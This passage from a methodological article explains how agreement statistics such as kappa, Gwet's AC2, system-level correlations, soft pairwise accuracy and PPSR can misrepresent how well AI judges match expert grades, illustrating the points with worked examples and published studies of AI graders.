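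When the correlation is positive, quadratic kappa is never higher than ICC(C,1), which is never higher than Pearson's r. De Raadt and colleagues give an example in which two observers rated a teacher on 35 items using a four-point scale. Pearson's r was 0.83, ICC(C,1) 0.81, quadratic kappa 0.77, linear kappa 0.68 and plain kappa 0.61. In their data, the correlations and quadratic kappa usually led to the same conclusion about the raters. But this depends on the raters' scores having similar averages and spreads, and AI judges' scores often differ from experts' in these respects. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs in a single pass, quadratic kappa was 0.359 and Pearson's r was 0.665.

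Several machine-learning contests, including one on essay scoring, have ranked entries by quadratic kappa. Vaughn and Justice show how to maximize it with a linear model. After centring the predictions and grades on zero, they divide the least-squares predictions by r, their correlation with the grades. Kappa then equals r. Because r is below 1, the division spreads the predictions out, so tuning a grader for kappa rewards extreme scores, as tuning it for the ICC does.

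### Pass-or-fail verdicts

With only two grades, several of the statistics in the earlier sections are equal. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show this in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* for Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, tau-b, the Matthews correlation and phi (φ), the usual name for r between two yes-or-no variables. Spearman's ρ equals r because ranks with only two values are a linear transformation of the verdicts. For tau-b, a concordant pair consists of one output that the overseer and the expert both pass and one that they both fail, and a discordant pair consists of one that only the overseer passes and one that only the expert passes. Counting these pairs gives the formula for φ.

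Reporting three of these coefficients for pass-or-fail verdicts would therefore add no evidence beyond reporting one. It is unclear how often papers do this. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 papers on AI judges, and those that reported several correlations mostly used graded scores, for which the coefficients differ.

Plain, linear and quadratic kappa also coincide with two categories, but they don't equal φ. Since kappa is the concordance coefficient, it is φ times Lin's penalty factor, which is below 1 whenever the overseer and the expert pass different shares of the outputs. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the experts pass 10 of 100 outputs:

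| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 5 | 5 |
| Expert fails | 0 | 90 |

The judge has an accuracy of 0.95, a φ of 0.688 and a kappa of 0.643. φ and kappa differ because the judge passes 5% of the outputs and the experts pass 10%. A judge that failed every output would have an accuracy of 0.90, but its kappa would be 0 and its φ undefined.

Neither kappa nor φ distinguishes strict judges from lenient ones. If we swap the two kinds of error, the experts pass 5 outputs and the judge passes those 5 plus 5 bad ones. Both statistics stay the same, although half of the outputs the judge approves are now bad. Approving bad work is the more worrying error for an overseer meant to stop it, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the whole table.

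A judge may also be allowed to answer that it can't assess an output. Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 cases in which both the judge and the human sometimes give this answer. Kappa is 0.42 if we drop the cases where either gave it, 0.39 if we count it as a fail and 0.37 if we treat it as a third category. Dropping those cases makes the judge look better here, and the result then covers only the 70 cases that both decided.

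### Skewed grades, scale length and exact matches

Kappa can be low when agreement is high. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of good proofs and 90% of bad ones. If half of the proofs are good, its kappa is 0.80. If only 5% are good, its kappa is 0.43, although it still grades 90% of the proofs correctly. Kappa is lower in the second case because two graders who mostly say "fail" will often agree by chance.

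The lower value reflects a real problem, though people often call this the kappa paradox. When 5% of the proofs are good, the judge passes 14% of all proofs, and two thirds of those are bad. The drop doesn't show that the judge has become worse at telling good proofs from bad ones. It is therefore risky to compare kappas from data sets with different shares of good work, just as it is risky to compare values of Pearson's r when one data set has a restricted range.

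*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes two paradoxes that Feinstein and Cicchetti identified, one of which concerns judges whose pass rates differ from the expert's. Suppose experts pass 60 of 100 proofs. One judge passes 70, of which 45 are good, and another passes 30, of which 25 are good. Both agree with the experts on 60 proofs, but the first has a kappa of 0.13 and the second has a kappa of 0.26, even though the second judge's pass rate is further from the experts'. This seems odd mainly because we treat equal accuracy as equal skill. The second judge also has a higher φ (0.31 against 0.13), because a larger share of the proofs it passes are good.

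Quadratic kappa also tends to rise with the number of categories, a finding Warrens cites from Brenner and Kliebsch (1996). For example, Overseer C's kappa is 0.942 on the full scale but 0.636 when the same scores are sorted into three bands. The sorting turns some one-point errors into differences of a whole band and hides others. A judge with a kappa of 0.8 on a 0-to-100 scale therefore isn't necessarily better than one with 0.65 on a four-point scale.

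The choice of weights can also make agreement look better. According to *The dependence of chance corrected weighted agreement coefficients on the power parameter*, quadratic weights gave a higher kappa than linear weights in 19 of 20 published tables, and researchers could exploit such lenient weights to report more impressive results.

Warrens's own objection is that quadratic kappa can ignore exact matches altogether. He constructed three tables for two raters with three categories. They differ only in how many items both raters put in the middle category:

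| Items both put in the middle | Exact agreement | Kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.448 | 0.165 | 0.344 | 0.500 |
| 21 | 0.680 | 0.459 | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 | 0.840 | 0.565 | 0.541 | 0.500 |

The formula with variances explains why. Multiplying its numerator and denominator by n turns the numerator into the sum of squared errors and the denominator into the sum of squared distances of both raters' scores from one rater's average. In these tables, one rater uses the lowest and highest categories equally often, so that rater's average is exactly the middle category. An item that both raters put in the middle category therefore adds nothing to either sum.

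The same thing can happen on a longer scale. The average expert grade in the running example is 3. If we added 100 outputs that C and the expert both graded 3, C's exact matches would rise from 25% to 94% and its MAE would fall from 0.75 to 0.06, but its quadratic kappa would stay at 0.942. Linear kappa would rise from 0.739 to 0.829.

Warrens therefore recommends linear kappa if a study reports only one number. This is sensible when matching the grade matters in itself, as it does for a student. The case for linear kappa is weaker if large errors are much more harmful than small ones. It is also weaker if the aim is to find out whether an overseer can tell good work from bad, because correctly giving an average grade to 100 average outputs is little evidence of that ability.

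### Gwet's AC2

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC2 as an alternative to kappa that is less sensitive to skewed grades. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical)* summarises his objection that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the ratings, including those that had nothing to do with chance. If two graders fail 95% of proofs because 95% are bad, the high fail rate doesn't show that they were guessing.

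AC2 has the same form as kappa, AC2 = (p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>e</sub>), but a different chance term. Here p<sub>a</sub> is the average agreement weight, which is 1 for an exact match and falls to 0 for the largest possible difference. For K categories, with π<sub>g</sub> as the average of the two raters' shares for grade g and T as the sum of all K² agreement weights,

p<sub>e</sub> = (T / K²) × [Σ π<sub>g</sub>(1 − π<sub>g</sub>) / (1 − 1/K)]

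The factor T/K² is the expected agreement between two raters who pick grades at random, with every grade on the scale equally likely. The factor in square brackets is 1 if the grades are evenly spread and 0 if they are all the same, and Gwet uses it to estimate how much guessing takes place. Chance agreement therefore falls as the grades concentrate on a few points of the scale, whereas in kappa it rises.

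Mahdavi and colleagues report AC2 for their proof graders but print a different formula, which keeps kappa's chance term and replaces the two raters' margins with their average. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a platform for human grading, uses the same approach for three or more raters and calls it a generalisation of Fleiss' kappa, which is the more accurate name. With quadratic weights, the averaged margins give a denominator of s<sub>x</sub>² + s<sub>y</sub>² + offset²/2. This is never larger than quadratic kappa's denominator, so the result can't exceed quadratic kappa. But for the olympiad shortlist problems, Mahdavi and colleagues report an AC2 of 0.479 and a quadratic kappa of 0.427, so the printed formula can't have produced their AC2. The formula also doesn't solve the problem of skewed grades.

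*Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) shows what Gwet's version does in practice. The researchers asked three AI models whether studies of spinal surgery should report each of 166 items, then compared the models' three-category answers with the level of consensus among a panel of surgeons.

| Model | Exact agreement | Linear kappa | AC2 | Answers in the top category |
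|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.506 | 0.191 | 0.356 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.512 | 0.152 | 0.355 | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.518 | 0.076 | 0.344 | 95.8% |

The published figures are enough to reconstruct GPT-5.2's table approximately. For that table, Gwet's formula with linear weights gives 0.34, which matches the reported value. Averaging the margins in kappa's formula would give about −0.15.

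İyigün and colleagues attribute the differences in kappa to the statistic rather than the models, since exact agreement and AC2 are nearly the same for all three models. They also found that the models' ranking by kappa changed when they grouped the five possible answers into three categories differently, which is a good reason not to rely on the ranking. But AC2 is not a better guide here. A model that put all 166 items in the top category would have an exact agreement of 0.494 and an AC2 of about 0.32, both close to those of the three real models, but its kappa would be 0. GPT-5.2's kappa of 0.076 correctly reflects that its answers, in these three categories, were hardly more informative than putting every item in the top one.

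The problem is worse with the 100 pass-or-fail outputs from the previous example. AC2 is 0.94 for the judge that finds half of the good outputs, and 0.89 for one that fails everything without reading it. AC2 is also higher for overseer B than for A (0.85 against 0.82, with quadratic weights). Their squared errors are equal, but B's scores are more bunched, which lowers the estimate of chance agreement. AC2 is therefore a poor measure of whether an overseer can distinguish between outputs, especially when most of them deserve the same grade.

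### "Substantial" agreement and the 0.70 threshold

Papers often describe kappa values in words. The most common labels come from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". They admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. Other versions exist. For example, *Matters arising*, a comment on a medical study, calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "good" and credits that scale to Cohen.

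These labels take no account of the weights, the number of categories or the spread of the grades, so a label reported without this information is of very little use for judging an overseer. For example, Overseer C's agreement with the expert is "slight" by plain kappa, "substantial" by linear kappa and "almost perfect" by quadratic kappa.

Automated essay scoring has a more specific convention, which requires a quadratic kappa of at least 0.70 between the program and a human grader. It comes from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. The reasoning is that when the correlation (r) is about 0.70, one set of scores accounts for half of the variance in the other. That applies to r, though, and kappa can also be 0.70 when the two sets of scores correlate perfectly but differ by a large offset.

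The threshold has since become less clear. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.70 as acceptable and 0.80 as the target for real use, and at one point attributes the 0.80 target to the 2012 framework. It calls agreement above 0.70 "substantial", a label that Landis and Koch apply from 0.61.

Their results also show why a fixed threshold can mislead. They had AI models grade student answers from state tests in Massachusetts. Claude Sonnet 4 was about equally accurate in mathematics and in reading comprehension:

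| Subject | Exact agreement | MAE | RMSE | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.9% | 0.505 | 0.779 | 0.808 |
| Reading comprehension | 51.3% | 0.504 | 0.735 | 0.890 |

Kappa is clearly higher for reading. Dividing the squared error by 1 − κ<sub>q</sub> gives the squared error expected under shuffling, which is about 3.2 for mathematics and 4.9 for reading. If the expected error for reading had also been 3.2, its kappa would have been about 0.83, so most of the gap comes from the wider spread of reading scores. With a threshold of 0.85, the model would have passed for reading and failed for mathematics, even though its average error was the same in both.

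Besides a quadratic kappa threshold of 0.70, the 2012 framework required the program's and human's average scores to differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations. Overseer A's kappa of 0.765 is above the threshold, but its two-point offset is 0.78 standard deviations of the expert grades, about five times the limit.

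## Why agreement on single outputs and on system averages can diverge

An overseer whose scores for single outputs are mostly noise can still rank AI systems almost perfectly, because random errors cancel in an average over many tasks. Conversely, an overseer can correlate well with the experts over all outputs and still rank the systems in reverse order. Measured agreement therefore depends on how we group the scores before calculating a statistic.

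### Four ways to group the scores

Gao and colleagues list four ways to calculate a correlation from a table of scores by task and system:

| Grouping | Calculation | Their name |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs pooled | One correlation over every output | Global level |
| Within each task | One correlation per task, over all systems' answers to it, then the average over tasks | Input level |
| Within each system | One correlation per system, over its answers to all tasks, then the average over systems | Item level |
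| System averages | Each system's average score first, then one correlation over the systems | System level |

These names aren't standard. Here, "item level" means within each system, but Deutsch and colleagues use "group by item" to mean within each task. Other papers use "item level" for any statistic on single outputs. An "item-level correlation of 0.6" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the formula.

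The within-task correlation measures whether an overseer can identify the best of several answers to the same task. The within-system correlation measures whether it can distinguish one system's good answers from its bad ones, which matters when only one system is in use. The correlation over system averages measures whether it can identify the better system. The pooled correlation mixes differences between tasks with differences between systems.

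Gao and colleagues ranked 32 automatic metrics on a set of summaries in 12 ways, combining each of four groupings with each of three coefficients (Pearson, Spearman and Kendall). No two combinations produced the same ranking, and the rankings differed more when the groupings differed.

### How averaging removes random error

Suppose system j has a quality q<sub>j</sub>, which has a variance of 1 across systems. The overseer and the expert both observe this quality with a random error on every output, and the errors are independent and have a variance of 9:

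x<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>j</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub> and y<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>j</sub> + f<sub>ij</sub>

1. Over single outputs, the scores and grades share only q<sub>j</sub>, so their covariance is 1. Each has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, so r = 1/10 = 0.10.
2. Averaging over n tasks leaves q<sub>j</sub> unchanged and divides the variance of the errors by n.
3. Over system averages, r is therefore 1/(1 + 9/n). With 100 tasks, this is 1/1.09 = 0.92.

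This is the Spearman–Brown formula from the section on the intraclass correlation, with tasks in place of raters. The overseer is worse than a constant guess on single outputs, with an RMSE of 4.24 against 3.16, but better on averages of 100 tasks, with an RMSE of 0.42 against 1.04.

Averaging doesn't remove an overseer's bias for or against particular systems, which could come from their style, for example. Suppose we add a bias b<sub>j</sub> to all of the overseer's scores for system j, where the biases have a variance of 1 across systems and are unrelated to quality.

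| Tasks per system | r with random error only | r with random error and a lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Averaging scores over tasks removes random error but keeps any bias for or against a system. The bias has little effect on single outputs, where it lowers r only from 0.100 to 0.095. It becomes the main source of error in system averages, and adding more tasks cannot raise r above 0.71.

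### How a pooled correlation can hide a reversed ranking

Tasks usually differ in difficulty, often by more than systems differ in quality. Suppose the expert grade is the sum of a task effect t<sub>i</sub> with variance 9 and a system quality q<sub>j</sub> with variance 1, and there is no random error. The overseer judges the tasks correctly but reverses the quality of the systems:

y<sub>ij</sub> = t<sub>i</sub> + q<sub>j</sub> and x<sub>ij</sub> = t<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>j</sub>

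Over all outputs, the covariance is 9 − 1 = 8 and both variances are 10, so r = 0.80. If every system answers every task, the task effects add the same amount to every system's average. The systems' averages then differ only because of q<sub>j</sub> in the expert grades and −q<sub>j</sub> in the overseer scores, so the correlation between expert and overseer averages is −1.

An overseer that never reads the answers can get an even higher pooled correlation. If it scores every output by task difficulty alone, x<sub>ij</sub> = t<sub>i</sub>, its covariance with the expert grades is 9 and r = 9/√(9 × 10) = 0.95.

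| Grouping | Overseer that reverses quality | Overseer that scores only the task |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs pooled | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Within each task | −1 | undefined |
| Within each system | 1 | 1 |
| System averages | −1 | undefined |

The within-task correlation shows the faults in both overseers, but the within-system correlation shows neither because it uses only the differences between tasks. This is a good reason to compare outputs within tasks, as acc<sub>eq</sub> and Pairwise Difference Pearson do, when the purpose is to compare systems.

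### How a distorted scale changes the averages

An overseer can also get system averages wrong without treating any system differently. Suppose the eight outputs in the running example come from two systems, P and Q, four from each. The table shows two ways to divide them.

| System | Outputs | Expert average | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, first division | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
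| Q, first division | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| P, second division | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Q, second division | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

In the first division, C's errors cancel within each system, so its averages are exactly right. In the second, most of its generous errors fall on P and most of its strict ones on Q, so its averages miss a full-point difference between the systems. With four outputs per system, this imbalance is due to chance, and scoring more outputs would fix it.

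B also misses the difference in the second division, because its scores stop at 5 and outputs that deserve more still get a 5. Scoring more outputs wouldn't fix this. So even if an overseer puts every pair of outputs in the right order or ties them, it may not put the system averages in the right order.

With three grades, a consistent scoring error can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose an overseer scores every output worth 1 as a 0 and gets the 0s and 2s right. One system's outputs are all worth 1, so its expert average is 1.0 and its overseer average is 0. Another system's outputs are worth 0 in 60% of cases and 2 in the rest, so both of its averages are 0.8.

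Suppose grades are only pass or fail, and the overseer passes a share a of the good outputs and a share b of the bad ones, whichever system produced them. It then passes b + (a − b)p of the outputs of a system whose true pass rate is p. This rises with p as long as a is larger than b, so the overseer's pass rates rank the systems correctly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows more generally that constant judge behaviour is enough to recover the ranking of systems with two score levels, but not with three or more.

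### A proof grader on IMO-Bench

IMO-Bench, a collection of olympiad test sets by Luong and colleagues, shows how far agreement on single outputs and agreement on system averages can diverge. Their ProofAutoGrader prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro with a problem, a proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines. They compared its average grades for 14 AI models with those of human experts and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems that Google had developed while working towards its 2025 olympiad entry, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

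The researchers also compared the grader's verdicts with the experts' on all 840 proofs by the 14 models. They differed most often over whether a proof was "Incorrect" (0 points) or "Partial" (1 to 3 points). Such an error changes a system's average less than mistaking an incorrect proof for a complete one. But the grader missed some high-level logical errors and marked down correct proofs that took an unusual route. Luong and colleagues therefore advise using it alongside human checks when individual grades have to be right.

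Agreement was much weaker in a separate test of 1,000 individual proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, chose the right one of four labels for 44.3% of the proofs, and the best model, o3, did so for 54.0%. Guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, since the four labels were roughly equally common. Gemini's mean absolute error was 30.2% of the scale, or about two points out of seven.

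Luong and colleagues attribute the difference both to averaging over 30 problems, which smooths out errors on single proofs, and to the separate test's setup, which gave models neither reference solutions nor marking guidelines. Both probably matter, but the published results can't show how much each contributes. Measuring the correlation or MAE between ProofAutoGrader's grades and expert grades on single proofs would help separate the two effects.

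The correlation of 0.93 on the advanced problems also depends heavily on one model. Google's olympiad model earned 65.7% of the available points, while six others earned between 2.9% and 7.1%. Google's model accounts for about 60% of the squared deviations among the 14 expert averages. A grader could reach a high r by scoring this model far above the rest, even if it couldn't correctly rank the six weakest, whose totals span only 9 of the 210 available points.

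### Five AI judges and 4,000 user votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether judges that disagree with people about single answers still rank systems as people do. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users read answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one. Five AI judges from three companies compared each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge changed its choice when the order changed, its verdict counted as a tie. Before collecting these verdicts, Han and Kim fixed their analysis and predicted a median kappa below 0.6 for single verdicts and a median Kendall's tau above 0.8 for the ranking of nine systems.

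The median kappa was 0.22, as low as expected, but the median tau was only 0.67. In the table, "lean" is the judge's average score for a company's systems minus the voters' average score for them, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Lean to Google | Lean to OpenAI | Lean to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.11 |
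| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | +0.25 |

The judges' leans probably explain much of the difference in tau. The users' votes put four systems from Google and OpenAI at the top and three from Anthropic at the bottom. Flash-Lite and Haiku lean in the same direction, which widens the gaps between the systems but mostly preserves their order. A judge that applied the typical voter's preferences more consistently would produce the same pattern, so this needn't be favouritism. Luna leans the opposite way, which scrambles the ranking. Sonnet and Opus both put Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters put it seventh.

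Collecting more verdicts didn't remove the leans. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each of the 23 pairs of systems on which the voters had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably matched the voters' preference on 22 pairs with only 25 verdicts. Even at the largest sample size available, Sonnet failed to match it reliably on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

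Agreement between judges was also a weak check. Haiku and Flash-Lite each got only one pair wrong, and both made the same error on it, so using both was no better than using one. Requiring Luna's conclusions to match another judge's removed most of its errors but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs.

The reference in this study is one user's vote rather than an expert grade. Users may prefer the less accurate answer, and single votes are noisy. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which the voter disagreed with the judges in 39% of the cases where all twelve judges chose the same answer. The kappas are also low partly because the researchers excluded votes for a tie, so every tie from a judge (12% to 22% of comparisons) counted as a disagreement. The median of 0.22 therefore shows little about how well the judges would agree with experts.

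The rankings are also uncertain. With nine systems, random errors alone could explain each judge's tau, so the evidence for systematic bias comes from the comparison by company. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. The researchers also dropped a sixth judge, an open model, after seeing some results, though they give a practical reason.

### Choosing a judge by its single verdicts

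Han and Kim's judges came out in nearly the same order by kappa and by tau. However, according to Han and Kim, *JuStRank* (Gera et al., 2025) showed that a judge's quality on single verdicts can differ from its quality in comparing systems. That study rated 48 judges by how closely their rankings of systems matched a leaderboard built from human votes.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, compared the two levels more directly. They ranked 12 AI judges by how often each agreed with people on single comparisons, and again by how well each reproduced the human ranking of the systems. The two rankings of judges differed substantially, even with the same tasks, systems and human judgements. System-level rankings of judges were much more similar to each other, even across different tasks and systems. Someone choosing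 a judge to compare systems should therefore test how well it ranks systems.

The method used to combine single scores into system scores also affects agreement. Llama-3.1-70B scored 18 systems' answers to the tasks in AlpacaEval, a set of user instructions. The systems' average scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, and their median scores had a correlation of 0.18. The correlation rose to 0.88 when the researchers used the same scores only to decide which answer to each task was better, then estimated each system's strength from its wins with the Bradley–Terry model. They suggest that most of the scores were nearly identical, so averages lost small differences that comparisons within a task kept.

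But the advantage didn't hold on Arena Hard, another set of instructions, where Mixtral-8x7B's averages had a correlation of 0.67 and its Bradley–Terry strengths only 0.27.

Strong agreement on system averages can also arise by chance when there are few systems. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score five models' interpretations of interviews with teachers. Claude gave the maximum coherence score to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people also rated, so the score couldn't distinguish good interpretations from bad ones. Yet across model averages, coherence had the highest correlation with the human ratings of the five automated scores (ρ = 0.67). Four of the five models had average coherence scores within 0.006 points of each other on a five-point scale. With only five models, a correlation this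 high could easily arise between unrelated rankings (p = 0.22).

### Outlying and closely matched systems

An outlier often inflates Pearson's r more over system averages than over single outputs, because there are fewer points. This is especially likely in studies that include a very weak baseline or a human-written answer among the systems. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024) reports human ratings of −0.99 for the uncorrected text and 0.99 for a fluent human rewrite, while four of the correction systems had ratings between −0.16 and −0.18. The researchers found that existing metrics couldn't reliably separate the best systems, and that most metrics correlated less well with human ratings on modern systems than on older ones.

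Gao, Liu and colleagues measured this loss of agreement on closely matched systems. Their best combinations of judge, tasks and scoring method reached a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena across all 18 systems. They then calculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems whose Arena ratings differed by less than a chosen amount. They left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped, because the human votes did not clearly rank those systems.

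Tau fell sharply for almost all judges as the gap between two systems' ratings narrowed. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval, it fell by about 0.25 when the researchers kept only pairs rated up to about 40 points apart. On Arena's scale, a 40-point gap means users prefer the higher-rated system about 56% of the time. Developers often compare two versions of one model, which may be at least this close, so a correlation of 0.96 over a wide range of systems is weak support for trusting the judge for such comparisons.

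Averaging over more tasks helps with such comparisons when the problem is random error. Gao, Liu and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of verdicts, using more tasks is better than making more comparisons on each task.

### Pairwise accuracy for systems

Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the overseer's averages put in the same order as the experts' averages. Without ties it equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau, so it contains the same information as tau but is easier to read. In Han and Kim's study, nine systems form 36 pairs. A tau of 0.89 means that the judge ordered 34 pairs as the voters did, 0.67 means 30 pairs, and 0.17 means 21, three more than expected by chance.

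Pairwise accuracy has few possible values when there are few systems, so overseers often tie. It also ignores how far apart the two systems in a pair are, as do other statistics that count pairs.

Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy to fix these problems in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024). It replaces the order of each pair with a p-value, which comes from randomly swapping the two systems' scores on each task. The p-value is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is clearly better, and near 0.5 if the data can't tell. For each pair, the overseer earns

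1 − |p<sub>expert</sub> − p<sub>overseer</sub>|

and soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs. Suppose the expert grades give p = 0.48 and the overseer's scores give 0.55. Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts this as an error, but the soft version gives 0.93, since neither found a real difference. If the expert p is 0.02 and the overseer's is 0.45, ordinary accuracy gives full credit and the soft version gives 0.57.

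The paper reports that soft pairwise accuracy is more stable when there are fewer systems or human scores and that it separates more metrics from each other. The WMT translation tasks have since adopted it for system averages.

The statistic has no fixed baseline. If the experts are certain about every pair, an overseer that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average. If the systems do not really differ, two unrelated sets of p-values still score about 0.67. The number of tasks also affects the score, because with enough tasks nearly every p-value approaches 0 or 1 and the soft version becomes the ordinary one. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call the statistic a heuristic because a p-value measures neither the size of a difference nor the probability that it is real.

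### Counting the human grades an overseer saves

Gao, Sicilia and Shi propose judging an automatic metric by how many human grades it saves. Their approach uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a small number of human grades with many automatic scores. To estimate how much better one system is than another:

1. Experts grade both systems' outputs on a random sample of the tasks, and the overseer scores both systems' outputs on all of them.
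2. We calculate the average expert difference between the systems on the graded tasks.
3. We calculate the overseer's average difference on the ungraded tasks and subtract its average difference on the graded ones.
4. We multiply the result of step 3 by a weight λ and add it to the result of step 2.

Step 3 has an expected value of zero because both groups of tasks are random samples, so it can't bias the estimate, even if the overseer strongly favours one system. It only corrects for chance in which tasks were graded. If, judging by the overseer's scores, those tasks happened to favour one system, step 3 moves the estimate towards the other.

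The benefit depends on how well the difference between two systems' overseer scores on a task predicts the difference between their expert grades. Let r be the correlation between these differences across tasks. With the best λ and many ungraded tasks, the method reduces the number of human grades needed for the same precision by a fraction of about r², which is 36% when r is 0.6 and 1% when r is 0.1. The average of r² over all pairs of systems is the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR).

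PPSR can be very different from the correlation over system averages. The overseer with only random errors in the first derivation reached r = 0.92 over averages of 100 tasks, but its PPSR is 0 because the difference in quality between any two systems is the same on every task and the overseer's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors. Its averages are useful to someone who trusts them without checking, but they don't make human grading cheaper. An overseer that reversed every expert grade would have a PPSR of 1, because squaring r removes its sign. The researchers therefore warn against reading PPSR as a measure of agreement.

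On six WMT data sets, 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems contained the true value only about 30% of the time when they were based only on scores from GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model. Adding some human grades raised this to close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human grades alone. Grading the two systems on different texts instead of the same ones increased the variance of the human-only estimate by between 16% and 181% on average.

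PPSR also separated metrics better than other system-level statistics. For English to German in 2022, 412 of the 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly under PPSR, compared with 355 under Pearson's r, 306 under soft pairwise accuracy and 196 under Kendall's tau. PPSR's rankings of the metrics were closer to those from Pairwise Difference Pearson than to those from system averages, which makes sense because PPSR and Pairwise Difference Pearson both use differences between outputs on the same task.

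In small samples, the usual test based on a normal distribution found too many false differences, so Gao and colleagues also provide a permutation test. They haven't tried the method outside translation. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, correcting its bias in this way can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

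## How errors in the expert grades limit measurable agreement

Averaging over many tasks removes random errors from the expert grades as well as from the overseer's scores. On single outputs, the experts' errors remain, so even an overseer that judged every output perfectly would sometimes disagree with them. The size of these errors determines how high each agreement statistic can go. We can estimate their size if at least two experts independently grade some of the same outputs.

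### Reliability and the attenuation formula

Suppose an expert grade y is the output's true quality t plus a random error e:

y = t + e

True quality here means the average grade the output would get from a very large number of experts. The errors average zero and are unrelated to true quality, to other experts' errors and to the overseer's scores. If σ<sub>t</sub>² and σ<sub>e</sub>² are the variances of t and e, the reliability of the grades is

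R = σ<sub>t</sub>² / (σ<sub>t</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²)

This is the share of the variance in the grades that comes from real differences between outputs. It determines two correlations:

1. Two experts' grades for the same outputs have only t in common, so their covariance is σ<sub>t</sub>². Each expert's grades have a variance of σ<sub>t</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>², so the correlation between the two experts is R.
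2. The overseer's scores x are unrelated to e, so their covariance with the grades equals their covariance with true quality.
3. The grades vary more than true quality does, by a factor of 1/√R in standard deviations. Dividing the same covariance by this larger spread gives r(x, y) = r(x, t) × √R.

The last equation is the attenuation formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. A perfect overseer has r(x, t) = 1, so its correlation with one expert is √R, the noise ceiling. Dividing an observed correlation by √R estimates the overseer's correlation with true quality.

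If R is 0.64, two experts correlate at 0.64, but a perfect overseer correlates with one expert at √0.64 = 0.80 because only one side of the comparison contains errors. An overseer with an r of 0.70 agrees with the expert more closely than another expert would, but is still below the 0.80 ceiling. Its estimated correlation with true quality is 0.70/0.80 = 0.875, while a single expert's is 0.80. In general, an overseer tracks true quality better than one expert does when r is above R, because r/√R is then larger than √R.

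Spearman's full formula also divides by the square root of the overseer's reliability. That makes sense for a psychologist studying how two traits are related, but not for testing an overseer, whose random errors are part of its performance.

Restriction of range also lowers reliability. If the outputs' true quality had half the variance, the same experts would have a reliability of 0.32/(0.32 + 0.36) = 0.47, and the ceiling would fall from 0.80 to 0.69. A ceiling from one data set therefore doesn't carry over to another, even with the same experts.

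### Averaging several experts

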